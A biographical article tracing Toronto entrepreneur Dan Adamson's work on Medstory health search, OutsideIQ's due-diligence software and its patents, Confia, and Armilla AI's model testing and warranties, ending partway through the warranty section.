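# Dan Adamson: a career in health search, compliance software and AI assurance

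## Health search at Medstory and Microsoft

Dan Adamson is a software entrepreneur in Toronto. He worked on health search at Medstory, a Californian start-up that Microsoft agreed to buy in February 2007, and then at Microsoft until about 2009. In July 2009 he founded OutsideIQ, which made due-diligence software, and in 2017 he sold it to the compliance company Exiger. He later co-founded Armilla AI, which launched in October 2021 to test AI systems and now insures them. In April 2024 he was interim chief executive of AutoAlign, an Armilla spin-off.

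Little is on record about Adamson's early years. The Festival of Authors' *Dan Adamson*, an undated biographical note, lists a B.Sc. from McGill University and an M.Sc. from the University of California, Berkeley, without subjects or years. It also connects him with the banking platform Confia. *Outside Intelligence Inc*, OutsideIQ's company profile on Gust, lists the Berkeley degree too, along with "key architect positions" at Targetbase, Southwest Airlines and Medstory. A software architect designs how the parts of a system fit together.

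### Vertical search and ontologies

A vertical search engine covers one subject, such as health or travel, rather than the whole web. One reason to build one is that ordinary words have several meanings. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Microsoft Launches Healthcare Search Site* (2007), Steve Shihadeh, who ran sales for Microsoft's health division, complained that a search for "earache" was as likely to bring up a heavy metal band as anything useful about treatment. An engine that searches only medical material mostly avoids this problem.

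People looking up an illness often lack the vocabulary to search for what they need. A newly diagnosed patient can type the name of the disease but not the names of the drugs for it. Medstory addressed this problem with an ontology, a structured list of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Its founder and chief executive, Alain Rappaport, was a physician who had earlier co-founded the artificial intelligence company Neuron Data. The patent *Domain knowledge-assisted information processing* (2009), which Rappaport, Adamson and Shih filed for in November 2005, describes Medstory's core method.

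Ontologies were not new, and the three inventors acknowledged that people have to build them and keep them current. In their example, even a modest sports ontology might need hundreds of teams and thousands of players and coaches, with a correction every time somebody retires or changes teams. Their solution was to list the concepts but let software work out many of the relations from documents.

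In the inventors' example, the ontology contains two athletes, Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan, and two sports, each with a handful of newspaper articles attached. The software counts the articles that each athlete shares with each sport. Ruth shares two with baseball and none with basketball, while Jordan shares two with basketball and one with baseball. From these counts, the software infers that Ruth belongs with baseball and Jordan with both sports, though nobody has entered either fact. The software can also use this method for a phrase that isn't in the ontology. A search for "home run" would bring up articles that overlap with those on baseball, so the system could offer baseball as a relevant concept.

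The method gives each concept *c* a relevance score for a query *q*. The score is based on the overlap *z* = |*h_c* ∩ *h_q*|, where *h_c* is the set of items (articles, trials, patents) that relate to the concept and *h_q* is the set that the query returns. The system converts the overlap into a normalised similarity score and applies two weights. One depends on the type of concept and has no effect when the system is only comparing drugs with other drugs. The other depends on the item or its source, so that recent articles can count for more than old ones, or clinical documents can count for more when the user is a doctor than when the user is a patient.

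Overlap shows that two things are connected but not how. A drug that treats a disease and a drug that researchers suspect of causing it would both turn up in articles about the disease. Rappaport and colleagues let people enter relations by hand, and the product sorted its concepts into types, but a high score was still a reason to investigate and not a medical finding.

### A search for "breast cancer"

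*Search Engine Dash-board* (2007), a second patent application by Rappaport, Adamson and colleagues, describes one search, screen by screen. The user types "breast cancer" with the "Health" tab open, the tab for patients and the general public. The page shows ordinary web results and eight categories: drugs and substances, conditions, procedures, clinical studies, complementary medicine, personal health, nutrition and people. Each category lists a few concepts, each with a bar called the "Medstory Meter". The longer the bar, the more strongly the concept relates to the query.

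Under drugs, the user sees tamoxifen. Clicking on it opens a menu with options to add tamoxifen to the current search, start a new search on tamoxifen alone, or go to a set page about it. If the user adds it, the search covers breast cancer and tamoxifen together. Adding a second drug from the list, anastrozole, narrows the search again. In a few clicks, the user has gone from the name of a disease to material on two treatments they need not have heard of before. A separate row of selectors switches the results from web pages to news, clinical trials or research articles. A researcher who opens the "Research" tab instead sees categories such as genes, molecular biology, research centres and experts, and can look through grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

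Keyword matching handles the same query differently. *How a Search Engine Might Rerank Search Results*, a commentary on a later Microsoft patent application, explains the usual procedure. The engine finds pages that contain the words, raises a page's score if the words occur often or are rare elsewhere on the web, adds signals of popularity such as links from other sites, and returns one ranked list. If the list is too broad, the user has to think of a better query, which is hard for a layperson facing a new diagnosis. Popularity can also mislead, since a much-visited general page may outrank a little-known one that answers the question.

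Plain word matching also misses synonyms. A search for the brand name Herceptin would not match a page that uses only the drug's generic name, trastuzumab. Medstory's method could rewrite the query "herceptin treatment" as three queries: one that accepts either name, one that adds "breast cancer", and one that looks for clinical trials. Rappaport and colleagues give this example in a passage on choosing advertisements, but they describe the same kind of expansion for ordinary searches.

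Patent applications show what inventors hoped to protect, which is not always what a company shipped. Medstory released a test version in July 2006, and *Health Search Engine Purchased* (2007), an outside report from Directions on Microsoft, describes the same "breast cancer" search on the live site. The site had categories such as drugs, nutrition and clinical studies, bars for relevance, and topics that a user could click to add to the search or to start a new one. The one clear difference is that the application has a whole panel for advertisements, while the site carried none in March 2007, although Medstory did give higher visibility to content from partners such as the Wall Street Journal.

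Esther Dyson, a technology analyst, gave the best-known description of the product when she called it "not so much a search engine, but an ontology engine", as Lohr reported in *Microsoft to Buy Health Information Search Engine* (2007) for The New York Times. She meant that it could identify health concepts rather than merely sort words and links. Judging by the patent, this is a fair description of the design. Dyson also told Lohr that Microsoft was getting some of the best technology in medical search, but that remark deserves more caution because she was an investor in Medstory. Lohr cites no test of whether people found better answers with Medstory than with an ordinary search engine, and Microsoft offered none when it announced the purchase.

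### The sale to Microsoft

Microsoft (2007) announced on 26 February 2007 that it had agreed to buy Medstory for an undisclosed price. Medstory's employees were to join the Health Solutions Group, a new Microsoft division, with Rappaport as general manager of health search. Microsoft had bought Azyxxi, a system for retrieving hospital patients' records, the year before. Peter Neupert, who led the division, called the Medstory purchase a first step towards a set of technologies for consumers.

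Competition in online health was growing. WebMD had just reported strong profits, Google was working on a health offering, and Steve Case, the former head of America Online, had backed a new consumer health site. Microsoft had also talked to Healthline, a rival health search company, about using its service, but Healthline's chief executive took the purchase to mean that Microsoft would now work alone.

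Neupert told Lohr that the longer-range aim was to connect search with a person's age, sex, medicines, family history and perhaps genetic markers, so that two people with the same question could get different answers. Rappaport described a similar purpose in Microsoft's *The Story on MedStory*, a conversation with the company's worldwide health director. He argued that links were not enough and that a search engine had to work out what its user intended.

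The first product came quickly, on 4 October 2007, when Microsoft launched HealthVault, a service in which people could store their health records. With it came HealthVault Search, a health search engine that also worked inside Live Search, Microsoft's general search engine at the time (Microsoft, 2007). HealthVault Search used Medstory's technology, and a Microsoft employee announced the change in a post titled *Medstory Now Integrated in Windows Live Search*.

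The search engine had gained advertising between the February plans and the launch. A search for "sleep aid" already put the sleeping pills Ambien and Lunesta at the top of the sponsored links, and Shihadeh told Pharmaceutical Executive that he expected the advertising opportunity to be very high. The search engine did not use the personal records that people kept in HealthVault. This was reassuring for privacy, but it meant that the individually tailored search Neupert had described was still some way off.

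### From Live Search to Bing Health

Microsoft replaced Live Search with Bing, which it opened to the public on 3 June 2009, the date of its *Check out Bing!* (2009). Health no longer had its own section. In *Microsoft's New Bing* (2009), a review for Information Today, Greg Notess found that a medical query such as "edema" triggered the health features automatically. Bing grouped results under headings such as symptoms, treatment and care, and included longer articles from the Mayo Clinic and other vetted publishers.

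That July, Rappaport explained in Microsoft's *Searching for Health Information* how Bing chose its headings for a query such as "diabetes". It combined what people commonly searched for with medical knowledge. Clicking "test" brought up a list of diabetes tests, which a system had compiled by mining medical documents and inferring which procedures were relevant. In January 2010 Microsoft extended its health search so that "type 2 diabetes" produced short lists of related conditions such as obesity, medicines such as insulin, and American medical centres active in the field. Rappaport described the change in Microsoft's *Bringing Knowledge into Health Search*.

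Bing's health search closely resembled Medstory. In both, software extracted related concepts from a body of medical documents, sorted them by type and offered them to the user as the next step. Rappaport does not mention Medstory in either post, so it is unknown how much of the original code survived, but the idea clearly did, and the same man was still in charge. The largest addition was material from established medical publishers, which Bing could show in full on its own page. Bing Health no longer exists as a separate service.

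### Adamson's part in the work

Adamson was chief architect at Medstory and a technical lead at Microsoft for Bing Health, according to the speaker's note in Finovate (2016) for his upcoming OutsideIQ demonstration. The Festival of Authors note also gives the Medstory title, and Gust gives the Microsoft one in a longer form, technical lead for the "Bing Health Team and Health Solutions Search". Speakers or their companies normally supply such notes, so their agreement adds little. Microsoft's announcement of the Medstory purchase and Lohr's report both mention Rappaport but not Adamson, which is not surprising for an engineer at a small company. Without independent confirmation, both titles rest on his own word.

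The patents are better evidence, and they support the substance of his claimed role, though not the job titles. Adamson is one of three inventors on Medstory's core patent, with Rappaport and Leo Shih, and one of four on the dashboard application, which adds Timothy Choe. He is also an inventor, with Rappaport and colleagues, on a follow-up that Microsoft filed in August 2007 and that was patented in 2012, also under the title *Domain knowledge-assisted information processing*. The addresses on these documents fit the rest of his biography. He lived in Dallas, the home of Southwest Airlines, while his co-inventors lived near San Francisco, and by the time of the 2012 patent his address was in Toronto. Patent Leaderboard's *Daniel Ryan Adamson*, an automated index, groups three of the Microsoft patents with two later ones under the same Toronto inventor. It omits the core patent, perhaps because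 he is listed there as "Dan". Adamson is a co-inventor on the Medstory patents, but Microsoft owns the rights to them.

The most telling document from Adamson's time at Microsoft is a patent application of 3 March 2009, which lists only him and Rappaport as inventors. It deals with the ambiguity that vertical search had avoided by leaving out most of the web. *How a Search Engine Might Rerank Search Results* uses the example of the word "cold", which almost certainly means the illness on a health site but might mean the weather on a general search engine. Rappaport and Adamson proposed scoring how closely each page matches a subject, for instance by counting its medical terms, and combining that score with the usual ranking. A search for baseball could then rank a page entirely about baseball above a more popular page about sport in general. This applied Medstory's approach to a general search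 engine, which was the task Microsoft faced with Bing. The application places Adamson close to the centre of the technical work three months before Bing opened, though it does not prove that he led a team.

Most of Adamson's work at Microsoft probably went into Live Search, HealthVault Search and the health features that Bing had when it opened, rather than the later release called Bing Health. Gust gives July 2009 as the founding date of OutsideIQ, a month after Bing opened. The Pew Research Center (2010) dates the launch of Bing Health to 12 January 2010, when Adamson had been running OutsideIQ for about six months. Microsoft described the January release as an enhancement, so a health team under the Bing name probably existed earlier. Adamson may also have stayed at Microsoft for a while after founding OutsideIQ, since no leaving date is on record.

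## OutsideIQ, its due-diligence software and the sale to Exiger

An early Gust profile of OutsideIQ, formally Outside Intelligence Inc., describes a ten-person Toronto business with annual revenue of about C$500,000, offering "Big Data Search and Analytics" to companies in general. By 2016 Adamson had narrowed its focus to due diligence, which means checking a person or company for legal, financial and reputational risk before doing business with them. Its product, DDIQ, searched for information on a name and wrote a report with links to its sources.

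### The trouble with searching for a name

Banks have to check whether their customers might be laundering money, and companies have to check whether their suppliers and agents pay bribes. HSBC came under court-appointed oversight after admitting in 2012 that it had allowed drug cartels to launder hundreds of millions of dollars, BNN Bloomberg reported. The rules were also spreading beyond banks. A new international anti-bribery standard, ISO 37001, required companies to carry out due diligence on their business associates, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cognitive computing platform to help companies implement anti-bribery management system* (2016). In a 2016 survey by the accounting firm BDO USA, 70% of manufacturers worried about complying with anti-corruption laws, up from 45% in 2013.

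Searching for a common name returns many false positives, such as news stories about other people with the same name. Someone then has to read them all, which is tedious for one customer and impractical for a large company's whole list of suppliers. Padmini Ranganathan of SAP Ariba, which runs a network for business purchasing, told Solarina Ho of Reuters in March 2017 that with software a company could screen 40,000 suppliers instead of its top 1,000.

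Michael Beber, the chief executive of the compliance company Exiger, complained in the announcement of its purchase of OutsideIQ that banks sometimes dropped good customers along with bad ones because they could not tell them apart (Exiger, 2017). He was selling a solution, but the problem is real for an honest customer who shares a name with a criminal.

### From a name to a report

A DDIQ user entered the name of a person or company. The software searched the open web, regulatory databases, paid databases and the deep web (pages that ordinary search engines do not index). It removed false positives and grouped duplicates, so ten copies of one news story did not look like ten problems. Finally, it classified the risks it found. Finovate's *FinDEVrNewYork 2016 / OutsideIQ* (2016) lists these steps in its notes for a presentation by Adamson.

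Each finding in the report linked to its source, so a colleague or a regulator could open the article behind a warning and check it. OutsideIQ had trained the software with help from financial crime investigators, according to A-Team Insight's *Alacra Adds OusideIQ Automated Due Diligence Reports to Compliance Platform*. Alacra, a research service for banks and law firms, sold the reports to its own customers. The version for ISO 37001 could also search in several languages and run further searches on a company's key stakeholders.

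In May 2016 OutsideIQ added a module that searched the open web every day for new risks and put them on a dashboard, where a person decided whether they mattered. Users no longer had to read a whole new report to find out what had changed. The announcement, *OutsideIQ Launches Real-Time Risk Monitoring Tool* (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2016), also described Exiger as OutsideIQ's partner in developing DDIQ.

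The hardest step is deciding whether an article is about the right person, and the marketing material doesn't explain how the software does this. The best guide is a patent application that Adamson filed in June 2013 with a colleague, Victor Lijachev. It refers to profiles "built by OIQ", the company's abbreviation for itself, so it probably describes the company's software fairly closely, though DDIQ may not have used every method in it.

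### Deciding who an article is about

*Method And System For Aggregate Content Modeling* (Adamson and Lijachev, 2014) begins with the example of a newspaper article that mentions a person whose name matches one on file. The name alone is not enough to show that they are the same person. The problem is to work out how much more likely a match becomes if the article also mentions the neighbourhood where the person on file works.

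They addressed this by keeping a profile of each person or company, made up of terms such as names, places and employers, and scoring every document against it. As in an ordinary search engine, a rare term counts for more than a common one. If a collection has *N* documents and *n_t* of them contain the term *t*, the term's weight is log(*N*/*n_t*).

The standard ways of comparing two documents were less useful. One of them, Euclidean distance, is based on the difference between the number of times a term appears in each document. A profile usually contains a term only once. An article that mentions the person's employer twice would therefore be just as far from the profile as an article that never mentions the employer at all. Adamson and Lijachev wanted repeated mentions to count in favour of a match. One of their alternatives comes down to this sum:

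score = Σ *s_t* × *f_t* × log(*N*/*n_t*)

Here *f_t* is the number of times the term appears in the document, and *s_t* is +1 if the term belongs to the profile and −1 if it belongs only to other profiles. A higher score means a more likely match. The inventors also suggested partial credit for near matches, such as a neighbouring town or a close date, and more weight for terms that appear near each other.

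In an example with invented names and numbers, a bank is checking a new customer, David Chen, who lives in Hamilton, Ontario, and works for Northgate Foods. The collection holds a million articles. The name "David Chen" appears in 1,000 of them, "Hamilton" in 10,000, "Northgate Foods" in 100 and "Vancouver", which belongs to another David Chen's profile, in 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, their weights are 3, 2, 4 and 2 respectively. Each term appears once in each article that mentions it.

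| Article | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A Vancouver court convicts a David Chen of fraud | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Tax officials in Hamilton fine a David Chen | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Hamilton police investigate David Chen of Northgate Foods for bribery | 3 + 2 + 4 | 9 |

The first and last articles are easy to judge, but the one about the tax fine is harder because Hamilton may have several David Chens. If the threshold is 4, the software accepts the article, and the bank may turn away an honest customer if it is about somebody else. Raising the threshold to 6 makes the software reject the article, so if it is about the customer, the bank takes him on without knowing about the fine.

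The threshold also determines how much work is left for analysts. Suppose the name search returns 200 articles, of which six are about the customer and two of those six report something serious. An analyst who spends five minutes on each article needs almost 17 hours to read them all. At the lower threshold, the software keeps 30 articles, including all six about the customer, and the analyst needs two and a half hours. At the higher threshold, it keeps five, all about the customer, and the analyst needs only 25 minutes but misses one of the two serious stories. The higher threshold would still look better in a sales demonstration because it produces no false positives.

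Adamson and Lijachev let companies choose whether to learn the threshold from examples, set it by hand, or show users the score and let them judge. They published no error rates and wrote that the thresholds still needed testing.

### When one match leads to another

Each match adds details to a profile, so the order of the matches can affect the result. In the inventors' example, an underwriter enters a company's name and address, and the software finds five records with roughly the same name. Two have the right address, and one of these also lists a second location. A third record has only the second location, but the software can now add it to the profile because an earlier match included that location. The last two records have different owners and addresses, so the software leaves them out. One of the accepted records gives another trading name, and a search for that name finds another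 record. The software then goes through a thousand other documents, such as news articles, and attaches the ones that score well enough.

Errors can spread in the same way. A wrong record adds a wrong address, which may bring in more wrong records and exclude the right ones. Adamson and Lijachev gave the example of a mix-up between two patients' medical records, which could leave one patient's record listing the other's illnesses.

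To limit this risk, they proposed a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that tries many sequences of choices, partly at random, and favours those that tend to end well. The software would simulate different orders of merging and raise or lower each record's score according to the results. It would then merge the records, starting with the highest-scoring and checking each one again before adding it. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't make up for a starting profile with too little detail to identify someone, as when the bank knows only the name "David Chen".

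### Deciding whether an article is true

A second OutsideIQ patent addresses the problem of articles that are about the right person but wrong. In *Method and System for Scoring Credibility of Information Sources*, Lijachev and Adamson (2020) sorted sources into known good, known bad and unknown, and scored each reported event by which sources had reported it. An event reported by at least one good source gets the top score, for example 10. An event reported only by unknown sources scores lower, and lower still if there are few of them. An event reported by a bad source and no good one scores lowest. The inventors fixed this order but left the exact numbers to be tuned.

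They combined this with a score for the source itself, based on who links to it. Search engines already used links this way, but Lijachev and Adamson also wanted to consider the words around the link, so that a link with the text "this content is wrong" would hardly count as a recommendation.

The scoring is weakest for local news. A small newspaper may be the only one to report a bribery case in its town, and the event score would then be low however good the reporting was. The inventors recognised that sharing few stories with national papers does not make a local paper untrustworthy. They relied on the link score to compensate, which seems optimistic for a paper that few other sites link to.

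The two OutsideIQ patents followed Adamson's work at Microsoft, where he helped design ways of scoring a page by its subject. According to Patent Leaderboard, the patent office granted the matching patent in July 2016, his last Microsoft patent in December 2017 and the credibility patent in June 2020. By then, Exiger's Canadian subsidiary owned the credibility patent.

### The business and the 80 percent claim

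OutsideIQ had about 40 employees by April 2017. Its customers included insurers, asset managers, lenders and investment banks, as well as Exiger. Adamson told Ho that revenue had tripled in two years, but that the company had spent heavily on research and did not expect to make a profit for another year. It was considering raising more money.

OutsideIQ's partnership with SAP Ariba prompted that interview. Ariba's network connected 2.5 million businesses, and the partnership gave OutsideIQ a way into supplier screening after years of selling mainly to financial institutions. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

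In that interview, Adamson also made his boldest claim for the software, that it could do 80 percent of the error-prone work that people did, in minutes instead of days, for a few dollars or tens of dollars. Ho's article includes no test, case study or customer's figures to support this. The 80 percent could refer to hours of labour, steps in an investigation or the share of relevant facts that the software finds. The difference matters because a bank might be worse off with a program that saves 80 percent of the hours but misses a fifth of the serious findings.

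The claim about speed is plausible, since software can search thousands of sources faster than a person can. A fair test of accuracy would give the same names to DDIQ and to experienced investigators, then count the wrong matches and missed risks on each side. OutsideIQ offered no such test with its claims, although Adamson told A-Team Insight that the reports went "deeper than most investigations". The growth in revenue suggests that customers found DDIQ useful, and Exiger knew the product well before buying the company, but neither fact shows how often DDIQ made errors.

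### Adamson on the limits of AI

In August 2016 Adamson wrote an article, *What's True of AI in 2016*, for the trade magazine KMWorld. He complained mainly that companies were selling "directed" AI, built and tuned for one task, as if it were "broad" AI with something like human intelligence. He blamed marketers for much of the confusion.

His main example was IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. He wrote that Watson was impressive, but that a core team of 20 researchers had built it for that game and it could not change its own algorithms while playing. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had taken 18 months of research on the game of Go. Adamson thought progress in AI should be judged partly by how much specialised work each success required.

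Adamson was glad that self-driving cars did not learn for themselves on the road. A car that copied other drivers might learn that rolling through stops saved time and fuel, and do it more and more because it had not experienced the rare accident that would teach it otherwise. For business software, he favoured systems that gather and sort evidence and leave decisions to people. He expected that a general system able to outthink a human would one day be possible, but that it was more than one generation of computing power and algorithms away.

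By these standards DDIQ was directed AI, and it divided the work as Adamson recommended. But OutsideIQ's marketing used language very close to the kind he was complaining about. Three months before the article, the company had announced that its monitoring module "has been trained to think and act like an investigator", and two months after it, the company described its ISO 37001 product as thinking like one too.

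### The sale to Exiger

Exiger announced on 27 April 2017 that it had bought OutsideIQ, its largest purchase up to then. Exiger had started out as the firm leading the court-appointed oversight of HSBC, and by 2017 it sold compliance advice and technology to banks, corporations and government agencies. It was already a customer of OutsideIQ and its partner in developing DDIQ.

The announcement gave no price. Ho reported a price of C$30 million, or about US$22 million, in *Compliance firm Exiger to buy OutsideIQ*, citing a person familiar with the agreement. BNN Bloomberg also reported 30 million dollars, in almost the same words, so both reports probably rely on the same unnamed source. The amount is plausible for a growing company of 40 people, but neither company confirmed it.

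Adamson said OutsideIQ sold itself to Exiger because only experts in financial crime could say which parts of compliance were ready for automation, and Exiger had those experts. Exiger planned to extend DDIQ to checking new bank customers and to reviewing alerts about suspicious transactions. The sale may also have had a financial motive, since OutsideIQ was still losing money and had been considering a new round of financing a month earlier.

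Adamson stayed on after the sale. An undated author's note in Law Matters, a publication of the Canadian Bar Association's Alberta branch, gives his title as President of DDIQ and Global Head of Cognitive Computing at Exiger Analytics. "Cognitive computing" was then a popular term for software meant to imitate human reasoning. He was still at Exiger on 26 September 2018, the date on his slides for the Exiger talk *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2018), given at an event of the US insurance regulators' association. He recommended that explainability be a requirement for AI systems, and possibly reproducibility too. This was an early sign of the interest in testing models that he later pursued at Armilla. No date for his departure from Exiger is on record.

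The DDIQ name outlasted the OutsideIQ name, and Exiger (2019) still listed DDIQ among its products in March of that year. Brandon Daniels, who ran Exiger's analytics division at the time of the purchase, is now its chief executive, and in 2026 he hired a new technology chief to expand its AI platform, according to GovCon Wire's *Exiger Appoints Former Zilliant Executive Adi Kavaler as CTO*. It is unknown how much of Adamson's software remains in that platform.

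### Confia and cannabis banking

Adamson's biographical note at the Festival of Authors also lists him as a co-founder of Confia, a banking platform that uses AI to serve high-risk industries. Confia was the trading name of PointChain, a company in Irvine, California, and the high-risk industry it served was cannabis. Many American states had legalised cannabis, but federal law still prohibited it, so banks were wary of the industry and many sellers had trouble keeping an account.

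In August 2021 Confia was offering cannabis companies accounts, cash deposits, payroll and supplier payments, along with automatic filing of the reports on suspicious activity and large cash transactions that regulators require (Confia, 2021). It covered California, was testing the service in Massachusetts and hoped to reach nine states by the end of the year. PointChain then connected its service to Lead Bank (ATM Marketplace, *Finzly delivers cannabis financial services company to Lead Bank's banking-as-a-service solution*, 2022). An escrow service, which could hold a buyer's money until a sale was complete, followed in April 2022 among other new products (Confia, *Cannabis Industry's Premier Technology Resource Rolls Out Payment Enhancements, Managed Escrow Services*, 2022).

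These announcements all quote Mark Lozzi as chief executive. None of them mentions Adamson or says who founded the company, so his own note is the only evidence of his role. The claim is believable because his work at OutsideIQ had involved automated checks on customers and payments, but it is unclear what he did at Confia.

Confia has since left cannabis banking. In September 2025, LeafLink, a wholesale cannabis marketplace, announced that it had acquired the customers on Confia's platform and moved them to its own banking service (LeafLink, 2025). Confia now sells anti-money-laundering software to financial institutions, much the same market OutsideIQ served.

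## Armilla AI: from testing models to guaranteeing them

Adamson founded his next company, Armilla AI, in Toronto in 2020 with Karthik Ramakrishnan and Rahm Hafiz. Armilla tested machine-learning models built by other companies. Hafiz had worked with Adamson at OutsideIQ and Exiger, and Ramakrishnan came from the Canadian company Element AI, according to Borthwick's *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI* (2021).

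Armilla AI launched publicly on 21 October 2021 with US$1.5 million in funding. Its best-known investor was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Other investors included Naval Ravikant's fund Spearhead and Two Small Fish Ventures, run by Alan and Eva Lau of the storytelling site Wattpad. Adamson was chief executive and Ramakrishnan was chief product officer.

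Bengio's support gave the new company credibility. At the launch, he said that checking models independently deserved as much attention and investment as building them. As an investor in Armilla, he stood to gain if customers agreed. In September 2022, Armilla and Mila announced a research partnership on bias and model testing. Bengio praised the company again, this time as Mila's scientific director, but the announcement did not mention his investment (Armilla AI, 2022).

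### What the software tested

Data scientists usually train a model on one part of their data and check its predictions on the rest. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but not whether it treats some customers worse than others. Armilla AI's *Why is good AI so hard to achieve?* (2023), an unsigned company post, adds that a very accurate model can be useless. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that never reports fraud is right 99.9% of the time.

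Armilla's platform ran more than 50 tests automatically and could repeat them as often as a customer wanted. Some tests measured accuracy, and others measured robustness, meaning whether a model still gave sensible results when its inputs were unusual or slightly wrong. Drift tests checked whether changes in the data had made a model out of date. One example in the company post is a hospital capacity model during the Covid pandemic, when the number of intensive care patients could rise beyond anything in the model's historical data. Bias tests compared the results for different groups of people.

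The FingerPrint framework identified where each model was most sensitive, so that a company could watch those parts closely once the model was in use. Armilla did not explain at the launch how FingerPrint did this. It probably involved perturbation testing, which Armilla later recommended. In this method, a tester systematically changes the inputs and checks how the output changes.

The platform also logged every test, problem and fix. An auditor could use the log to see what a company had known about a model before releasing it.

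### Working through a test for bias

Ramakrishnan said at the launch that Armilla had found faults in models that charged single women more for home insurance. He did not name an insurer or give figures, so the numbers below are invented.

An insurer may sensibly leave sex and marital status out of its pricing model, but other inputs can act as proxies, revealing that information indirectly. Armilla AI's *AI Bias Bar Keeps Rising for HRTech* (2023) gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where a hobby or a long career gap may hint at a person's sex. To check for proxies, the insurer's tester needs to know which customers are single women, even though the model doesn't use that information, so an insurer that has deleted it can't measure the bias.

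The tester starts by comparing premiums for similar homes.

| Customers | Older homes | Newer homes | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single women | 60% of the group, paying $1,500 | 40% of the group, paying $1,100 | $1,340 |
| Everyone else | 40% of the group, paying $1,400 | 60% of the group, paying $1,000 | $1,160 |

Single women pay $180 more on average. Part of the difference is legitimate, because more of them live in older homes, which cost more to insure. If they paid what everyone else pays for the same type of home, their average would be $1,240, so housing explains $80 of the gap. The other $100 appears in both types of home and needs another explanation.

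The tester now takes individual customers' files and changes one input at a time. Changing the occupation from primary school teacher to engineer lowers the premium by $150, but only in households with one adult. The model is using the combination of occupation and household size as a rough proxy for being a single woman. A tester who looked only at two-adult households would have missed this.

The next step is to check the claims records. If single women claim no more than other people in similar homes, the extra $100 has no basis in risk. The insurer can retrain the model without the occupation input and rerun all the tests to see whether the change has made the model less accurate. If single women do claim more, the insurer has to find out whether the law allows pricing by gender in this context, since it does in some and not in others. People have to decide whether the gap measured by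 the software is acceptable.

Armilla gave more detail about a test on public data from a German lender. The bank had removed immigration status from its data so that its AI would not discriminate against new immigrants. Armilla found that the system discriminated anyway, because housing details, such as living in a block of flats, were closely correlated with immigration. infonews.ca's *New Toronto company can alert firms to unintended consequences in their AI*, a Canadian Press report from the day of the launch, describes the case. Other researchers could repeat this test because the data is public, but nobody outside Armilla can check its home insurance findings.

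### Did AI governance exist in 2021?

Adamson said at the launch that AI governance was not failing, because "it doesn't even exist". This was wrong for banks. The US Federal Reserve had issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and expected banks to have their models checked by people who had not built them. Adamson had sold software to banks for years and presumably knew this.

His co-founder Ramakrishnan gave a different account the same day, telling the Canadian Press that banks had been "doing models for 20-plus years" and that the trouble was speed. He said that checking one model by hand took six months to a year, and that an average-sized bank had more than 400. At that rate, a bank checking every model once a year would need at least 200 checks under way at any time. Ramakrishnan was selling a product, but his figures make a better case for automated testing than the claim that nobody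 was governing AI.

Governments had made rules too. In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board had issued a directive on automated decisions in the federal government, along with a tool for assessing their risks. The European Union's data protection law gave people some rights over decisions computers made about them. Borthwick described the initiatives so far as a patchwork and regulation as still in its infancy.

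Adamson was more accurate about companies outside banking. In May 2021 Patrick Hall of bnh.ai, a law firm specialising in AI, told BigDATAwire (2021) that banks and national security agencies had used machine learning for decades. But he said companies were now deploying it "like bubblegum machines" without testing it properly, including for bias.

A month after the launch, Adamson gave Borthwick a more careful, defensible version of his launch slogan. He said his team had seen some good practices in the industry and some very bad ones, but "nothing done great".

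### Adamson on oversight, 2021 to 2023

In the same interview, Adamson argued that companies should improve their AI systems without waiting for governments. He wanted "a lot more disclosure" and more robust models, and he accepted that technology was only part of the solution. He also agreed that people should be able to find out how an automated decision about them was made, in line with his advice to insurance regulators in 2018. His message to policymakers was that the technology to provide such explanations already existed.

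This was reasonable for a model that sets insurance prices from a few dozen inputs, since a tester can change each one and see how the price changes. It is much less convincing for large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to a prompt and which Armilla was working with by 2023. Adamson also had a commercial interest in the argument, because a legal duty to explain decisions would have brought Armilla customers.

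He was more modest about Armilla's work in a course on AI bias at the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre. His team checked whether promotions in a dataset were fairly distributed between men and women, then tried several corrections, including retraining the model. The results raised "both ethical and technical issues", he said in the institute's *Bias in AI Program*, and the project helped his data scientists keep up with current methods.

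By June 2023, the boom in generative AI had shifted attention to that technology. In *Armilla AI launches AutoAlign product to help enterprises test generative AI* (Got, 2023), Adamson said companies were in an "arms race" in which they could either release something "half-baked" or fall behind their competitors. He said Armilla was trying to create a "middle way". In VentureBeat's *Armilla AI debuts AutoAlign allowing enterprises to fine tune their AI models*, he urged companies to test models before deploying them and not "just shoot from the hip".

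Bengio had gone further that March by calling for a six-month halt in AI development. His position is compatible with Adamson's but addresses a different problem. A bank can test its chatbot thoroughly before customers use it, as Adamson recommended, but that doesn't determine whether the developer of the underlying model should slow down. In these years Adamson spoke about the businesses that use AI and said little about the laboratories that build the most powerful systems.

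According to his Festival of Authors biography, Armilla works with standards bodies and regulators. There is no record of Adamson himself making a regulatory submission in this period.

### A refund if the model fails

In 2023 Armilla joined Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme in which start-ups develop products with help from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. According to Lloyd's (*Armilla AI*), the company designed a warranty and a liability policy there. The warranty, Armilla Guaranteed, came out first, on 28 September 2023.

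The maker of an AI product submitted it to Armilla, which assessed its performance, fairness, robustness and security. Armilla said the assessment took a few hours. If satisfied, it gave the product an "Armilla Verified" badge and offered a warranty. If the product then missed its performance targets, the buyer would get the licence fee back.

The money came from Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, whose business includes reinsurance (insuring other insurers). They were responsible for fulfilling the warranty (Armilla AI, 2024). This mattered to buyers because Armilla had only 13 full-time employees in February 2024 and could hardly have paid many refunds itself.

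A warranty like this needs a precise target. One early customer, BUDDI AI, sold software that assigned billing codes to patients' charts. BUDDI promised hospitals that the software would code more than 70% of their charts each month with 95% accuracy. A hospital could check both numbers, while a promise of "reliable" coding would have been open to dispute.

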